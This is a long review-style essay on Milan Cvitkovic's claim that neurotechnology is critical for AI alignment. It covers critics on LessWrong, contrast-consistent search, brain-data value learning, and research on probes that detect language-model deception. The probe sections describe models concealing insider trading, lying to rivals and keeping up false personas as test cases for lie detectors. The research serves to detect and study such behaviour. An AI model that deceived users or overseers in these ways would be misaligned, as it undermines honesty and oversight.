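# Milan Cvitkovic's "Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment" and its critics

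## The essay and the case it makes

"Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment" is an essay by Milan Cvitkovic, a neurotechnology entrepreneur and former AI researcher. Cvitkovic argues that people who want to make AI systems safe need better tools for measuring and altering the human brain. He published the essay on a personal website and linked to it on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, noting that the site had no comments section and inviting feedback. The essay dates from about 2023, and no later than May 2024, because a comment on the LessWrong post calls Jan Leike the head of alignment at OpenAI, a job he left that month.

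AI alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. It is hard partly because developers train a modern AI model, a very large network of numbers, on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour as rules. A model can score well throughout training without learning the aim its developers had in mind. Most people who work on the problem do direct alignment work, which is research on the AI systems themselves. They devise training methods, test what models do, and try to look inside them. Looking inside a model, rather than judging it by its output, is called interpretability. When a chatbot gives a false answer, for example, the answer alone does not show whether the model lacked the right information or had it and produced something else. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described understanding how models work as a task of overriding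 importance.

Cvitkovic proposes that alignment research also study the people whose intentions and values an AI system should follow, by measuring their brains.

### Tools that read and alter the brain

Cvitkovic defines a neurotechnology as any tool that directly observes or alters the state of a nervous system from outside. Antidepressants, caffeine, electrodes and scanners all qualify, but exercise, films and virtual-reality glasses do not, because they change the brain only through the body's ordinary channels.

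Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) reads brain activity. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change, giving researchers an indirect, rather slow picture of the whole brain without surgery. In a 2022 talk in Lisbon, available as Protocol Labs' *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology*, Cvitkovic described researchers who trained a generative AI model on such scans and used it to reconstruct the face a person was looking at. Transcranial magnetic stimulation alters brain activity, using a coil held near the head to produce a changing magnetic field that sets off small electric currents in the tissue underneath. US regulators have approved the treatment for depression.

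A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the nervous system into a computer, sends signals back, or does both. In *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance profiled Noland Arbaugh, who was the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink and can move a cursor by thought. Such implants are only now moving from short laboratory sessions to long-term use at home. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) found that the evidence on their safety is fragmented and comes from small groups of patients, some of whom appear in more than one study.

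Most of these tools came out of medicine. Neuralink is a partial exception, because worry about AI motivated its founding and its long-term goals include "merging" humans with AI. People still dispute what merging would involve and whether it would help.

Cvitkovic has worked in both AI and neurotechnology, and is now chief executive and co-founder of Integral Neurotechnologies. The company's recruitment notice, *Pitch us a job*, lists Cvitkovic's earlier work as an AI researcher and software engineer, and as the first employee of Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up research organisations around single technical goals. Another founder of Integral is the neuroscientist Philip Sabes, who had earlier helped to found Neuralink, according to IEEE EMBS's *Philip Sabes*. Integral's first product is a small implant that records from and stimulates deep parts of the brain, for patients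 with severe neurological or psychiatric disorders. Cvitkovic therefore has a professional stake in funding for neurotechnology. But Integral recruits as a medical company, and its business does not obviously depend on whether the argument about AI is right.

### The argument of the essay

The essay sets out numbered propositions with numbered reasons under them. Only one of these, the second reason under Proposition 1, appears in the public discussion of the essay, where a LessWrong commenter named Joseph Emerson restated it before questioning it. The rest of the case as given here comes from the Lisbon talk and a long report Cvitkovic published in 2022, which show how Cvitkovic thinks about the subject but not what the essay's other propositions were.

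The reason Emerson restated concerns definitions. Researchers want to know whether an AI model does certain things that people do, such as believing or lying. To find out whether a model lies, they need a definition of lying exact enough to check against the model's internal workings. The concept comes from human life, and humans are the systems we can be most confident really do lie, so the best way to validate a definition is to test whether it picks out what happens in the brain of someone who is lying. That requires instruments that can observe the brain in enough detail.

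A later research proposal, *Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1*, credits Cvitkovic with many of its ideas and develops the argument in more detail. It starts from the claim that behaviour cannot settle whether a system has beliefs. A model that gives a wrong answer may be lying, may have misread the task, or may have lacked access to the relevant information when it answered. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the model's internal states, and current theories of cognition are too imprecise to guide that work. The proposal then adds a second use for brain measurements, which is to test interpretability methods. Researchers hope to apply these methods to AI systems far more general than the ones they developed them on. The human brain is a general intelligence they can already test them on, and human volunteers can report what they believe and lie on request.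 The proposal acknowledges a large overlap with Cvitkovic's reasoning but does not specify which ideas are his, so it is unclear whether the essay includes this second use.

In the talk, the case starts instead from Cvitkovic's intuition that human values come from the brain, whatever one thinks about the philosophy of morality, and that anyone who objects is using a brain to do so. People can learn something about what goes on in their heads through introspection and language. But after a few thousand years of using both, nobody has produced a statement of human morality that looks suitable for aligning an AI, so Cvitkovic thinks it prudent to try other approaches.

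The brain produces all our moral judgments, which is a reason to look there for information about our values, but little more. It also produces all our arithmetic, and nobody would learn arithmetic from a scan. Knowing where moral judgments originate doesn't settle the empirical question of whether brain recordings contain information about values that speech and conduct leave out.

In the talk, Cvitkovic moves from "alignment needs knowledge of the brain" to "alignment needs neurotechnology" by claiming that neuroscience is held back mainly by its tools, so better neuroscience requires better neurotechnology. Without this claim, the argument would support new theories, or fresh analysis of existing recordings, just as much as new devices. Cvitkovic presents the claim as a personal judgment and spends only a couple of sentences on it.

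Cvitkovic does not expect much from the tools already in hospitals either. When a reader of the 2022 report doubted that fMRI or scalp electrodes had produced anything relevant to large-scale risks, Cvitkovic agreed that existing imaging and stimulation methods were probably not the important ones, except as aids to other technology. Cvitkovic's hopes rest on instruments still in trials or in the laboratory, such as ultrasound imaging of brain activity.

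"Critical" could mean that nobody will align advanced AI without neurotechnology, or that neurotechnology would help a great deal and ignoring it is a mistake. The argument about definitions supports the stronger reading only if alignment requires researchers to recognise human-like mental states in a model, and if they cannot validate their definitions of those states without measuring brains. Emerson doubts the first condition because researchers might be able to define deception by its effects and remove whatever in the model produces them.

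The talk supports only the weaker meaning. Cvitkovic told the Lisbon audience that neurotechnology was "not a silver bullet" but an important part of broader work on AI safety, and that nobody should cut back work on language-model safety, interpretability or governance to make room for it. Cvitkovic also expected AI to transform society in the near future, but thought none of neurotechnology's uses for AI was likely to matter within five years. If Cvitkovic had also thought neurotechnology strictly necessary, it would follow that alignment was out of reach for the next several years, a conclusion Cvitkovic did not draw. Cvitkovic may have strengthened the claim by the time of the essay. On the available evidence, though, "very useful, and neglected" is the better reading of the overall position, and only in the argument about definitions does Cvitkovic attempt a stronger claim.

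### The 2022 report

Cvitkovic wrote the earlier report for people deciding where to give money. A shorter version went to a prize competition in which Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, invited suggestions for new causes to fund. As is usual for such proposals, the report has sections on the problem's importance, its neglectedness (how little money and labour it already receives) and its tractability (how far extra money would help).

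Besides AI, the report covers neurological and psychiatric disorders, which by Cvitkovic's calculation made up about 21% of the global burden of disease in 2019, along with direct relief of suffering, improvements in reasoning and self-control, and research on consciousness. These topics are tied together by a policy that Cvitkovic calls differential neurotechnology development, which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies before the others. The order matters because the same kinds of tool can do serious harm. Cvitkovic gives the example of a device that increases empathy and accidentally leaves a society too tolerant of antisocial behaviour. A government might also use such tools deliberately to monitor or change its citizens' values.

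On AI, the report describes three routes by which neurotechnology might lead to safer systems.

The first is data on human values. Brain imaging might detect moral intuitions and doubts that people never put into words, or help separate a moral judgment from the motivated reasoning around it. This could give AI systems more and better data to learn from.

Another route is to learn from the brain's design. Cvitkovic suggests that the human brain may be the closest thing we have to an optimiser aligned with human values, so an AI system that copied parts of how the brain works might be safer. A complete copy, known as a whole-brain emulation, would share the values of at least the person copied.

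Finally, neurotechnology might change humans so that they reason and communicate better, which might help them coordinate on AI. A reliable lie detector would also let a company that sells powerful computing hardware check a customer's promise not to build dangerous systems with it.

The argument about definitions is not among these routes, which helps explain why the essay's title claims more than the earlier report does. More data on values and a safer design would be welcome, but a developer could imagine managing without either. Managing without neurotechnology is much harder if researchers cannot tell whether a model is lying until they have studied lying in the brain, so the word "critical" in the title depends on this argument.

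The report warns that digital neurotechnologies could give a hostile AI system a new way to influence the people who use them. Even a device that only reads the brain might show such a system whether its attempts at persuasion were working. A better understanding of the brain might also give AI researchers ideas for more powerful algorithms, with no assurance beforehand that the safer kinds of AI would benefit most. Cvitkovic concludes that neurotechnologies are too varied for general speculation about their risks and benefits to be very useful, and calls for much more research comparing particular neurotechnologies with particular alternatives in AI safety. The report maintains that differential neurotechnology development is at least worth considering as part of a portfolio.

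The essay's suggestions about AI are correspondingly modest. One is to fund a workshop where AI safety researchers and neurotechnologists would plan experiments, since almost no neurotechnologists were working on the subject. A group met in January 2023 to discuss what neurotechnology could contribute to alignment, and described its write-up, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, as preliminary.

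The step from "worth considering" to "critical" is hard to justify without a new finding or argument. The argument about definitions is the only candidate on record, and much of the case for the title depends on whether it holds.

### The response on LessWrong

The essay drew little discussion on LessWrong, with only two substantive comments, both friendly. Emerson accepts that human concepts need testing in humans but asks whether alignment needs those concepts at all. The other commenter used to argue, around 2010, that neuroscience was important for working out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. They were glad to see the idea revived, but thought the essential ingredient was neuroscience, with its theories and insights, rather than neurotechnology alone.

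The second comment has a one-word reply, "Agree!", presumably from Cvitkovic. If so, Cvitkovic concedes that better instruments will not be enough without better theories. The thread shows no reply to Emerson.

Neither commenter asked whether neurotechnology could arrive in time to matter, or whether the same money would do more good in direct alignment work. Readers of the 2022 report raised such doubts. One of these readers was a former BCI researcher who had left for investing after seeing how slowly the field moved.

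## Whether alignment needs human concepts defined in the brain

Cvitkovic makes two separate demands about definitions. He wants researchers to define a concept such as lying precisely before they look for it in a model, and to validate the definition in humans by measuring brains.

The demand for precision is well founded. Researchers often look for a concept in a model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, points out that probing can only find concepts that someone has already defined well enough to label examples. If researchers are confused about what lying is, their labels for it will be unreliable.

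The claim that humans provide the best test is harder to defend. Thormann (2026), in a philosophical paper on strategic deception, notes that there is no consensus on what belief is, even in humans. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal representation with a certain function, such as tracking the truth. Interpretationists hold, roughly, that people believe whatever best makes sense of their conduct. Brain recordings could help to test a representationalist definition but would be of little use in testing an interpretationist one, so anyone who proposes to validate a definition of belief in the brain has already sided with the representationalists.

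### Emerson's objection

Emerson suggests that researchers could define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, instead of asking whether a model does what humans do when they deceive. The false beliefs belong to the person deceived, so the definition can apply to a model whether or not the model has beliefs. Researchers would look for the internal operations that lead to this behaviour and change the model until the behaviour stopped. Emerson allows that they might need a higher-level account of how models work, something like a cognitive science for AI, but it would not have to match human cognitive science.

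Emerson's example is a language model that answers a question correctly in one context and falsely in another. The model may be lying, which means at least that it is contradicting something it believes. Or the context may have prompted it to play a character who would give the false answer, and the model itself may have no relevant beliefs or intentions. If researchers knew what lying consists of in the human brain and looked for the same thing in the model, they would detect the lie but miss the persona, which might have no human counterpart. A definition based on behaviour could cover both, since the user gets a false answer either way. Emerson was not sure how convincing this argument was, and asked Cvitkovic for reasons to think human concepts are essential.

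I don't think a purely behavioural definition can do quite this much, is one natural reply, and the difficulty lies in the word "pursuit".

That word excludes honest mistakes, such as those a model makes because its training data is out of date, but it also means researchers have to say what a model is aiming at. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that telling strategic deception from simpler behaviour always involves claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may be no fact that settles those claims.

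Smith and colleagues' own comparison with animals suggests an approach that doesn't require scanning brains, though. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. To find out whether the dog means to mislead its owner or has only learned that whining opens the door, an experimenter can have the owner look sceptical and see whether the dog changes its approach. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a model by rewriting its prompt, although Smith and colleagues expect this to be laborious.

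Emerson's alternative also assumes that researchers can find the internal causes of bad behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of trying to explain models through their internal mechanisms have given little insight into what models do. If they are right, Emerson's plan has a serious problem. Cvitkovic's argument has the same problem, because researchers would still have to find the brain-tested definition inside a model.

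### The proposal to test a lie detector on people

Emerson also wrote the later research proposal that builds on Cvitkovic's ideas, and takes the other side in it. Besides arguing for studying brains, Emerson considers training models to say only what is verifiably true, which would avoid the need to define belief. Emerson replies that people will find it harder to check what models say as the models improve, and that a speaker can mislead with carefully chosen truths. If AI cognition turns out to be unlike ours, Emerson thinks we should be very cautious about applying words like "deception" to it. This last point doesn't really answer the earlier objection that we could prevent the bad behaviour without settling whether the human word applies.

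The proposal's method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks inside a model for a direction that separates true statements from their negations, without labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for each version. After doing this for many questions, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the probe does not simply learn which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible,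 averaged over all the pairs:

(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. Neither term uses the correct answer to the question. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS looked like a lie detector because of a test in which the prompt was full of wrongly answered questions. That prompt cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

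Emerson proposed repeating the work on people, using ultra-high-field fMRI, which has stronger magnets than ordinary scanners and gives a finer picture. CCS would search the recorded brain activity for a direction that separates statements the volunteer accepts from those the volunteer rejects. Researchers could check the answer by asking the volunteer. Emerson drew different lessons from the possible results:

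- If CCS found such a direction, there would be some reason for optimism that similarly simple methods will work on more general AI systems.
- If people turned out not to encode truth in so simple a way, researchers should find out how they do evaluate it, and then look for that process in AI.
- If the signal changed when volunteers lied, or if they could hide it by thinking about something else, researchers should worry that an advanced AI could do the same.
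- If CCS missed beliefs that people had formed without language, it might miss similar beliefs in AI.

A positive result would be weaker evidence about the brain than it might seem. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) points out that fMRI averages signals over space and time, which can make highly non-linear brain activity look linear in the recording. A negative result might just mean that the scanner was too coarse. Emerson expected the experiment to provide useful evidence but not definitive answers.

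Emerson does not appear to have published any results, but was still presenting the idea in 2024, in a short talk at a Foresight workshop on neurotechnology and safe AI titled *Validating / finding alignment-relevant concepts using neural data*.

### What researchers learned about CCS

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind had hoped to build a deception detector with CCS. But in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), they proved that a probe can sort questions in any way and still satisfy the CCS objective perfectly.

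In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "banana" to both versions of half the questions, and "shed" to both versions of the rest. A probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 on every banana question, and do the reverse on every shed question. Its penalty would be zero, because its two probabilities always add up to one and it is never undecided, but it would have learned nothing about truth. In practice, CCS often learned to separate banana questions from shed questions. When the text described someone else's opinion, CCS could learn to predict that opinion instead of the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues thought there was a more than 95% chance that CCS would not be directly helpful for alignment.

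Later results support this. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS does not reliably find a good solution on every dataset. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS scored 63.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a newer method that also needs no labels scored 90.9%.

All this makes the proposed brain experiment much less attractive in its original form. A false statement may also surprise a volunteer more than a true one, or be less familiar, and CCS could pick up either difference. Researchers could still test a better interpretability method on humans. But they found the problems with CCS without any human data, using a proof and words they inserted into a model's input. This kind of mistake is much easier to look for in a model than in a brain, because researchers can change a model's input at will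 and read all its activations.

### Lie detectors built from model data alone

If brain measurement were necessary, lie detectors built without it should face some obstacle that only brain data could remove. They have faced many obstacles, but researchers have so far made progress on several using models alone.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on situations unlike the training examples, including one where the model conceals insider trading, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions had AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random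 honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be of limited use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the cases when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when set to flag 1%.

It can also be unclear what a probe has learned. Jayabahu trained a model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. That probe scored 0.006 at detecting the truth in conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly everything backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. This was an easy case because the secret bit appeared in the prompt, but better-chosen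 examples from the model fixed the problem.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested something very close to Emerson's persona example. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model's ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This definition deliberately includes falsehoods told in character, because they can do users the same harm.

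Most of the older probes did reasonably well on Llama when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. But a probe could get those scores by detecting the character's instructions. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same instructions, one probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438. Many of the probes had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes along with telling the truth. The team then trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, and it scored 0.976 on the same test.

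These results support the demand for precise definitions, since the older probes failed where their training examples had not separated truth from obedience. But they count against the claim that this separation has to be tested in humans. They also suggest Emerson was right that researchers can choose a definition to fit the harm. The new probe is not a general solution. Von Klinski and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters, used single-turn conversations, and expect to find more confounding factors.

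*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that one well-validated concept of deception would be enough. Across 2,000 probes, choosing the single best one improved performance only modestly, while matching probes to types of deception could improve it much more.

However, behaviour alone can miss differences inside a model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measured how far various kinds of training moved a model's representations of false claims towards those of true ones, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Training Llama on answers in the style of a historical figure moved that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training moved them by 0.124, and training that made the model broadly malicious moved falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. Yet when challenged, the thoroughly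 trained characters defended their false claims 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the malicious model. Similar behaviour accompanied rather different internal changes, as one would expect from Emerson's proposal. But the researchers found this difference by looking inside the models, without comparing them with humans.

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as a shorthand and acknowledge that their probes may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. A defender of Cvitkovic could say that human data would probably be most useful here, because people can tell us which familiar statements they disbelieve.

 

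Smith and colleagues describe a related problem with the labels. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept up the claim so persistently that they thought its belief about itself had changed. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises similar doubts about whether models trained to lie for tests hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. It addresses the problem with further tests, such as checking whether a trained belief carries over to new situations. Researchers understand human volunteers better in this respect, but they still learn what a volunteer believes mainly by asking when there is no reason to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues established what their models "believed" in the same way.

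### Whether a definition would carry over from brains to models

Even a definition that worked perfectly on brains would help only if it also applied to models. Thormann suggests defining belief-like and desire-like states by what they do, which is to jointly cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system wants if its beliefs are true. Such a definition could apply to a brain or a model without treating either as the template for the other. A definition tied more closely to how the brain works would apply to models only if they worked similarly.

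Some evidence suggests that AI models and human brains represent information in similar ways. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* found that simple linear methods could match fMRI activity to AI models' internal representations of images, text and sound. Other researchers have found that language models that are better at predicting the next word also tend to predict brain responses to language better.

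A model can predict brain activity without working as the brain does. The cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin made this objection in 2023, pointing out that different mechanisms can perform the same function. Image models, for instance, often recognise objects by texture, where people rely on shape. Texture and shape are correlated in ordinary photographs, so a model could use an object's texture to predict the brain's response to its shape.

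Confounding factors affect brain studies as well as probes. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) examined the common practice of locating a visual concept by finding the brain regions that respond strongly to it. Nearly 70% of the regions found this way were responding to something correlated with the concept instead. Testing against carefully chosen alternatives reduced the error rate considerably, much as better training examples improved the lie detectors. Researchers using brain data therefore still have to separate a concept from its correlates, and belief is likely to be harder to isolate than a visual category. These comparisons between brains and models mostly concern perception and language, so they don't establish whether brains and models have anything in common when they represent a belief or tell a lie.

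## Whether brain research can supply human values or safer designs

In the 2022 report, Cvitkovic also hopes to learn what people value by measuring their brains, and to make AI safer by copying some of what makes people behave well. Neither idea depends on brains and AI models having anything in common when they lie.

### What a brain signal could add to a rating

Developers already train AI models on human judgments. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This method collects only judgments that people consciously reach and choose to report. Cvitkovic imagines capturing unspoken intuitions as well, by having people wear a brain-imaging device in daily life while smart glasses record what they are reacting to.

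Cvitkovic also wants to measure wellbeing, because people are bad at remembering and predicting their own. An AI system's objective could then include measured wellbeing. Cvitkovic acknowledges that the system might raise the measurement without improving anyone's life, for instance by stimulating the brain's pleasure circuits directly.

Human values may also belong to groups, in which case no single brain contains them. Cvitkovic suggests modeling many people's moral judgments, with a separate model for each person. If each model's errors were much smaller than the differences between people, an AI could consult all the models as a "moral parliament", far faster than it could consult the people themselves. Someone would still have to decide whose judgments to include and how to combine them, which brain scans can't determine.

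An earlier LessWrong post considers how brain data might improve training. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit, and a ten-point rating about 3.3 bits. A commenter on the post suggested that a BCI could read many reactions together, such as how funny, gross or exciting a person finds an answer, since nobody can introspect on fifteen scales at once. Fifteen independent ten-point scales could carry about 50 bits. But some of the relevant brain regions are deep and hard to record from, and the commenter had no view on whether the extra scales would help with alignment. The post does not settle whether brain signals would be much better than asking people for finer ratings.

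Researchers would also have to work out what the signals mean, presumably by comparing them with what people say they feel. This creates a problem for the technology's most attractive use. If researchers calibrate a detector of moral judgments on people's reports, they need another reason to trust it when it contradicts those reports.

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) hypothesizes that brain recordings can add information to ordinary training data. A person's observable actions, A(t), are a projection of their brain activity, B(t), because the actions come from the brain. A recording of that activity, B*(t), adds something to ordinary training data only if it contains information that A(t) leaves out. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, describes the approach as largely unexplored for high-level cognition.

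The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who supplied most of the ideas in the LessWrong post, asked how much more meaningful data half an hour with a BCI would yield than half an hour at a keyboard. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long review on which Cvitkovic commented in draft, collected figures that help to answer this:

| Source of data | Task | Bits per second |
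|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | Talking | 39 |
| Electrophysiology | Decoding speech | 13.33 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 |
| Electrodes in the cortex | Decoding handwriting | 6.56 |
| Scalp electrodes (EEG) | Spelling | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound | Decoding intended movements | 0.087 |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and none of them involved moral judgment. Still, talking to people currently yields more information than any of these methods and costs much less. Mineault and colleagues conclude that brain data will be worth collecting only if it becomes competitive on bits per dollar, or if it contains something behaviour cannot reveal. The second condition seems more promising for human values, since people may be unable to explain an intuition or unwilling to admit a motive.

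So far, researchers who use brain signals as feedback have mostly extracted a yes or a no. When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that because this response is involuntary, people can give feedback without interrupting what they are doing. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), this feedback helped a robot arm with seven joints learn faster to reach around obstacles. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) applies the idea to language models, again with a binary signal of satisfaction. That could be very useful to someone with severe paralysis, but most people could give the same feedback with a thumbs-up button.

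Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, tried more directly to teach AI human values from brain data. They used fMRI scans of people who had read short scenarios and rated how immoral the actions were. They trained four language models to predict the brain activity, to answer questions from a test of everyday moral judgment, or to do both.

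Adding the scans did not reliably improve scores on the moral test. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% with scans and 79.0% without, but DeBERTa-v2-xlarge averaged 52.9% with scans and 64.1% without. The training also did not make the models significantly better at predicting brain activity. The correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.271 to 0.273 for DeBERTa and fell slightly for two other models. The models predicted activity in regions associated with morality no better than in visual regions, which Karpov and colleagues included as a control.

 

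This failure is only weak evidence against the values route. The models were small, with at most 864 million parameters, and the dataset was limited, which Mineault and colleagues suggest may explain the result. Still, the values route has not yet been successfully demonstrated.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

Better data on human values may also not solve the main problem. When someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether BCIs could help AI models understand human values, a commenter objected that alignment is about making an AI's thinking "aimable at all". A model could accurately predict that people would condemn an action and take it anyway, much as a con artist can understand a victim well and still cheat them.

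*Neuroscience and Alignment*, a post from the same community of AI safety researchers, replies that the human brain is a working example of a value-aligned system. Something in people's brains moves them to act on human values, not just know about them. If researchers understood that mechanism, they might be able to build an equivalent into an AI. The author expects this to be feasible because brains and artificial neural networks probably work for some of the same reasons.

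This answer is reasonable, but it changes the proposal. Collecting more moral judgments is no longer enough, and researchers now need to know how the brain turns a judgment into a motive.

One commenter on the post argued that researchers must first decide which processes in the brain count as values, and that they can't learn this from bottom-up measurement. The commenter would rather find value-like structures inside AI models and steer them using human preferences, since an account that also had to fit the brain would be harder to find. Cvitkovic replied that this might work if alignment is fairly easy, but that a model might have no values close enough to ours to steer towards.

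Another commenter compared the brain's moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole perfectly. Social pressures and biological limits shape it throughout life, so the same algorithms might behave differently in a brain hundreds of times larger. Cvitkovic thought most people would still not want to kill their friends and family for something meaningless, and that finding out what holds our values in place is a technical problem. That may be right about the strongest attachments, but it is less reassuring about how a person would treat strangers after gaining enormous power, which is closer to the situation of an advanced AI.

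### Borrowing from the brain's design

The 2022 report suggests several ways to copy the brain selectively. If different circuits control exploration and self-preservation, for instance, a developer could imitate one without the other. Researchers might also ask a person and a brain-like AI the same moral question and compare the AI's computations with a scan of the person's brain.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a more developed theory. An essay in Asterisk explains that he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

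The theory has to explain how innate circuits can respond to ideas that evolution could not have anticipated. Suppose a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem:

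- A Thought Assessor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem.
- Inputs that help it predict the steering signal keep their influence, while the others weaken.
- Learned concepts can then set off the prediction, and the steering subsystem can respond with a reward or a punishment.

Some evidence supports the general picture. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send different teaching signals to different parts of a learning centre. Neither finding shows that Thought Assessors exist, and the essay in Asterisk describes the theory's details as far from validated.

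Byrnes wants to identify the innate drives behind human social and moral instincts and build an edited version of them into AI. This addresses the objection about motivation, and researchers would not have to decode everything an adult has learned about morality. However, the plan depends on future AI having a brain-like architecture that learns continually, guided by signals from such drives. Byrnes expects this, but many AI researchers think large language models do not need it. If they are right, his theory would contribute little to AI safety.

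Byrnes's proposal overlaps with one of seven approaches that Mineault and colleagues assess:

- Modelling the brain's sensory systems looks feasible in laboratory animals but remains speculative in humans.
- Simulating a brain and body from recordings of activity and behaviour might reproduce useful properties such as cautious exploration.
- Simulating the brain's biology in detail is probably many years away.
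- Building better cognitive architectures could give AI more human-like assumptions about unfamiliar situations.
- Training AI on brain data has yet to produce a clear result relevant to safety.
- Inferring the brain's reward functions is attractive, but current methods struggle to tell rival possibilities apart.
- Applying neuroscience methods to interpretability has already worked, although AI researchers may have absorbed most of the useful ideas.

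The work on rewards shows what a safer design might look like. Many human drives weaken as we satisfy them. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being so once they have drunk enough. Mineault and colleagues argue that an AI with drives like this would stop making paperclips long before it had turned the world into them. But they also note that other human rewards, such as food and perhaps money, do not saturate completely, so copying the whole human reward system would not guarantee moderation.

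Humans are also an odd model of safety because we wage war and favour our own groups. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter by one of the review's authors, accepts this and recommends copying only the useful parts. It concedes that neuroscientists understand many of those parts poorly, including how we balance competing rewards and how we cooperate.

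Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, questions whether AI should resemble the brain. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with the help of a move that almost no human would have played. Cheung concludes that developers should care whether AI achieves the outcomes we want, regardless of whether it thinks as we do. This is a good argument against treating brain-likeness as a measure of ability. It is weaker as an argument about safety, because the rules of Go already defined what counted as winning, while specifying what we want from AI is much of the alignment problem.

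### Results from training on brain recordings

Training on brain data has succeeded most clearly in speech and vision. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained speech models to predict the fMRI responses of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The tuned models needed about a fifth as much data to match the original models at predicting a new person's brain activity. With the full data, their predictions were up to 50% better than the original models'.

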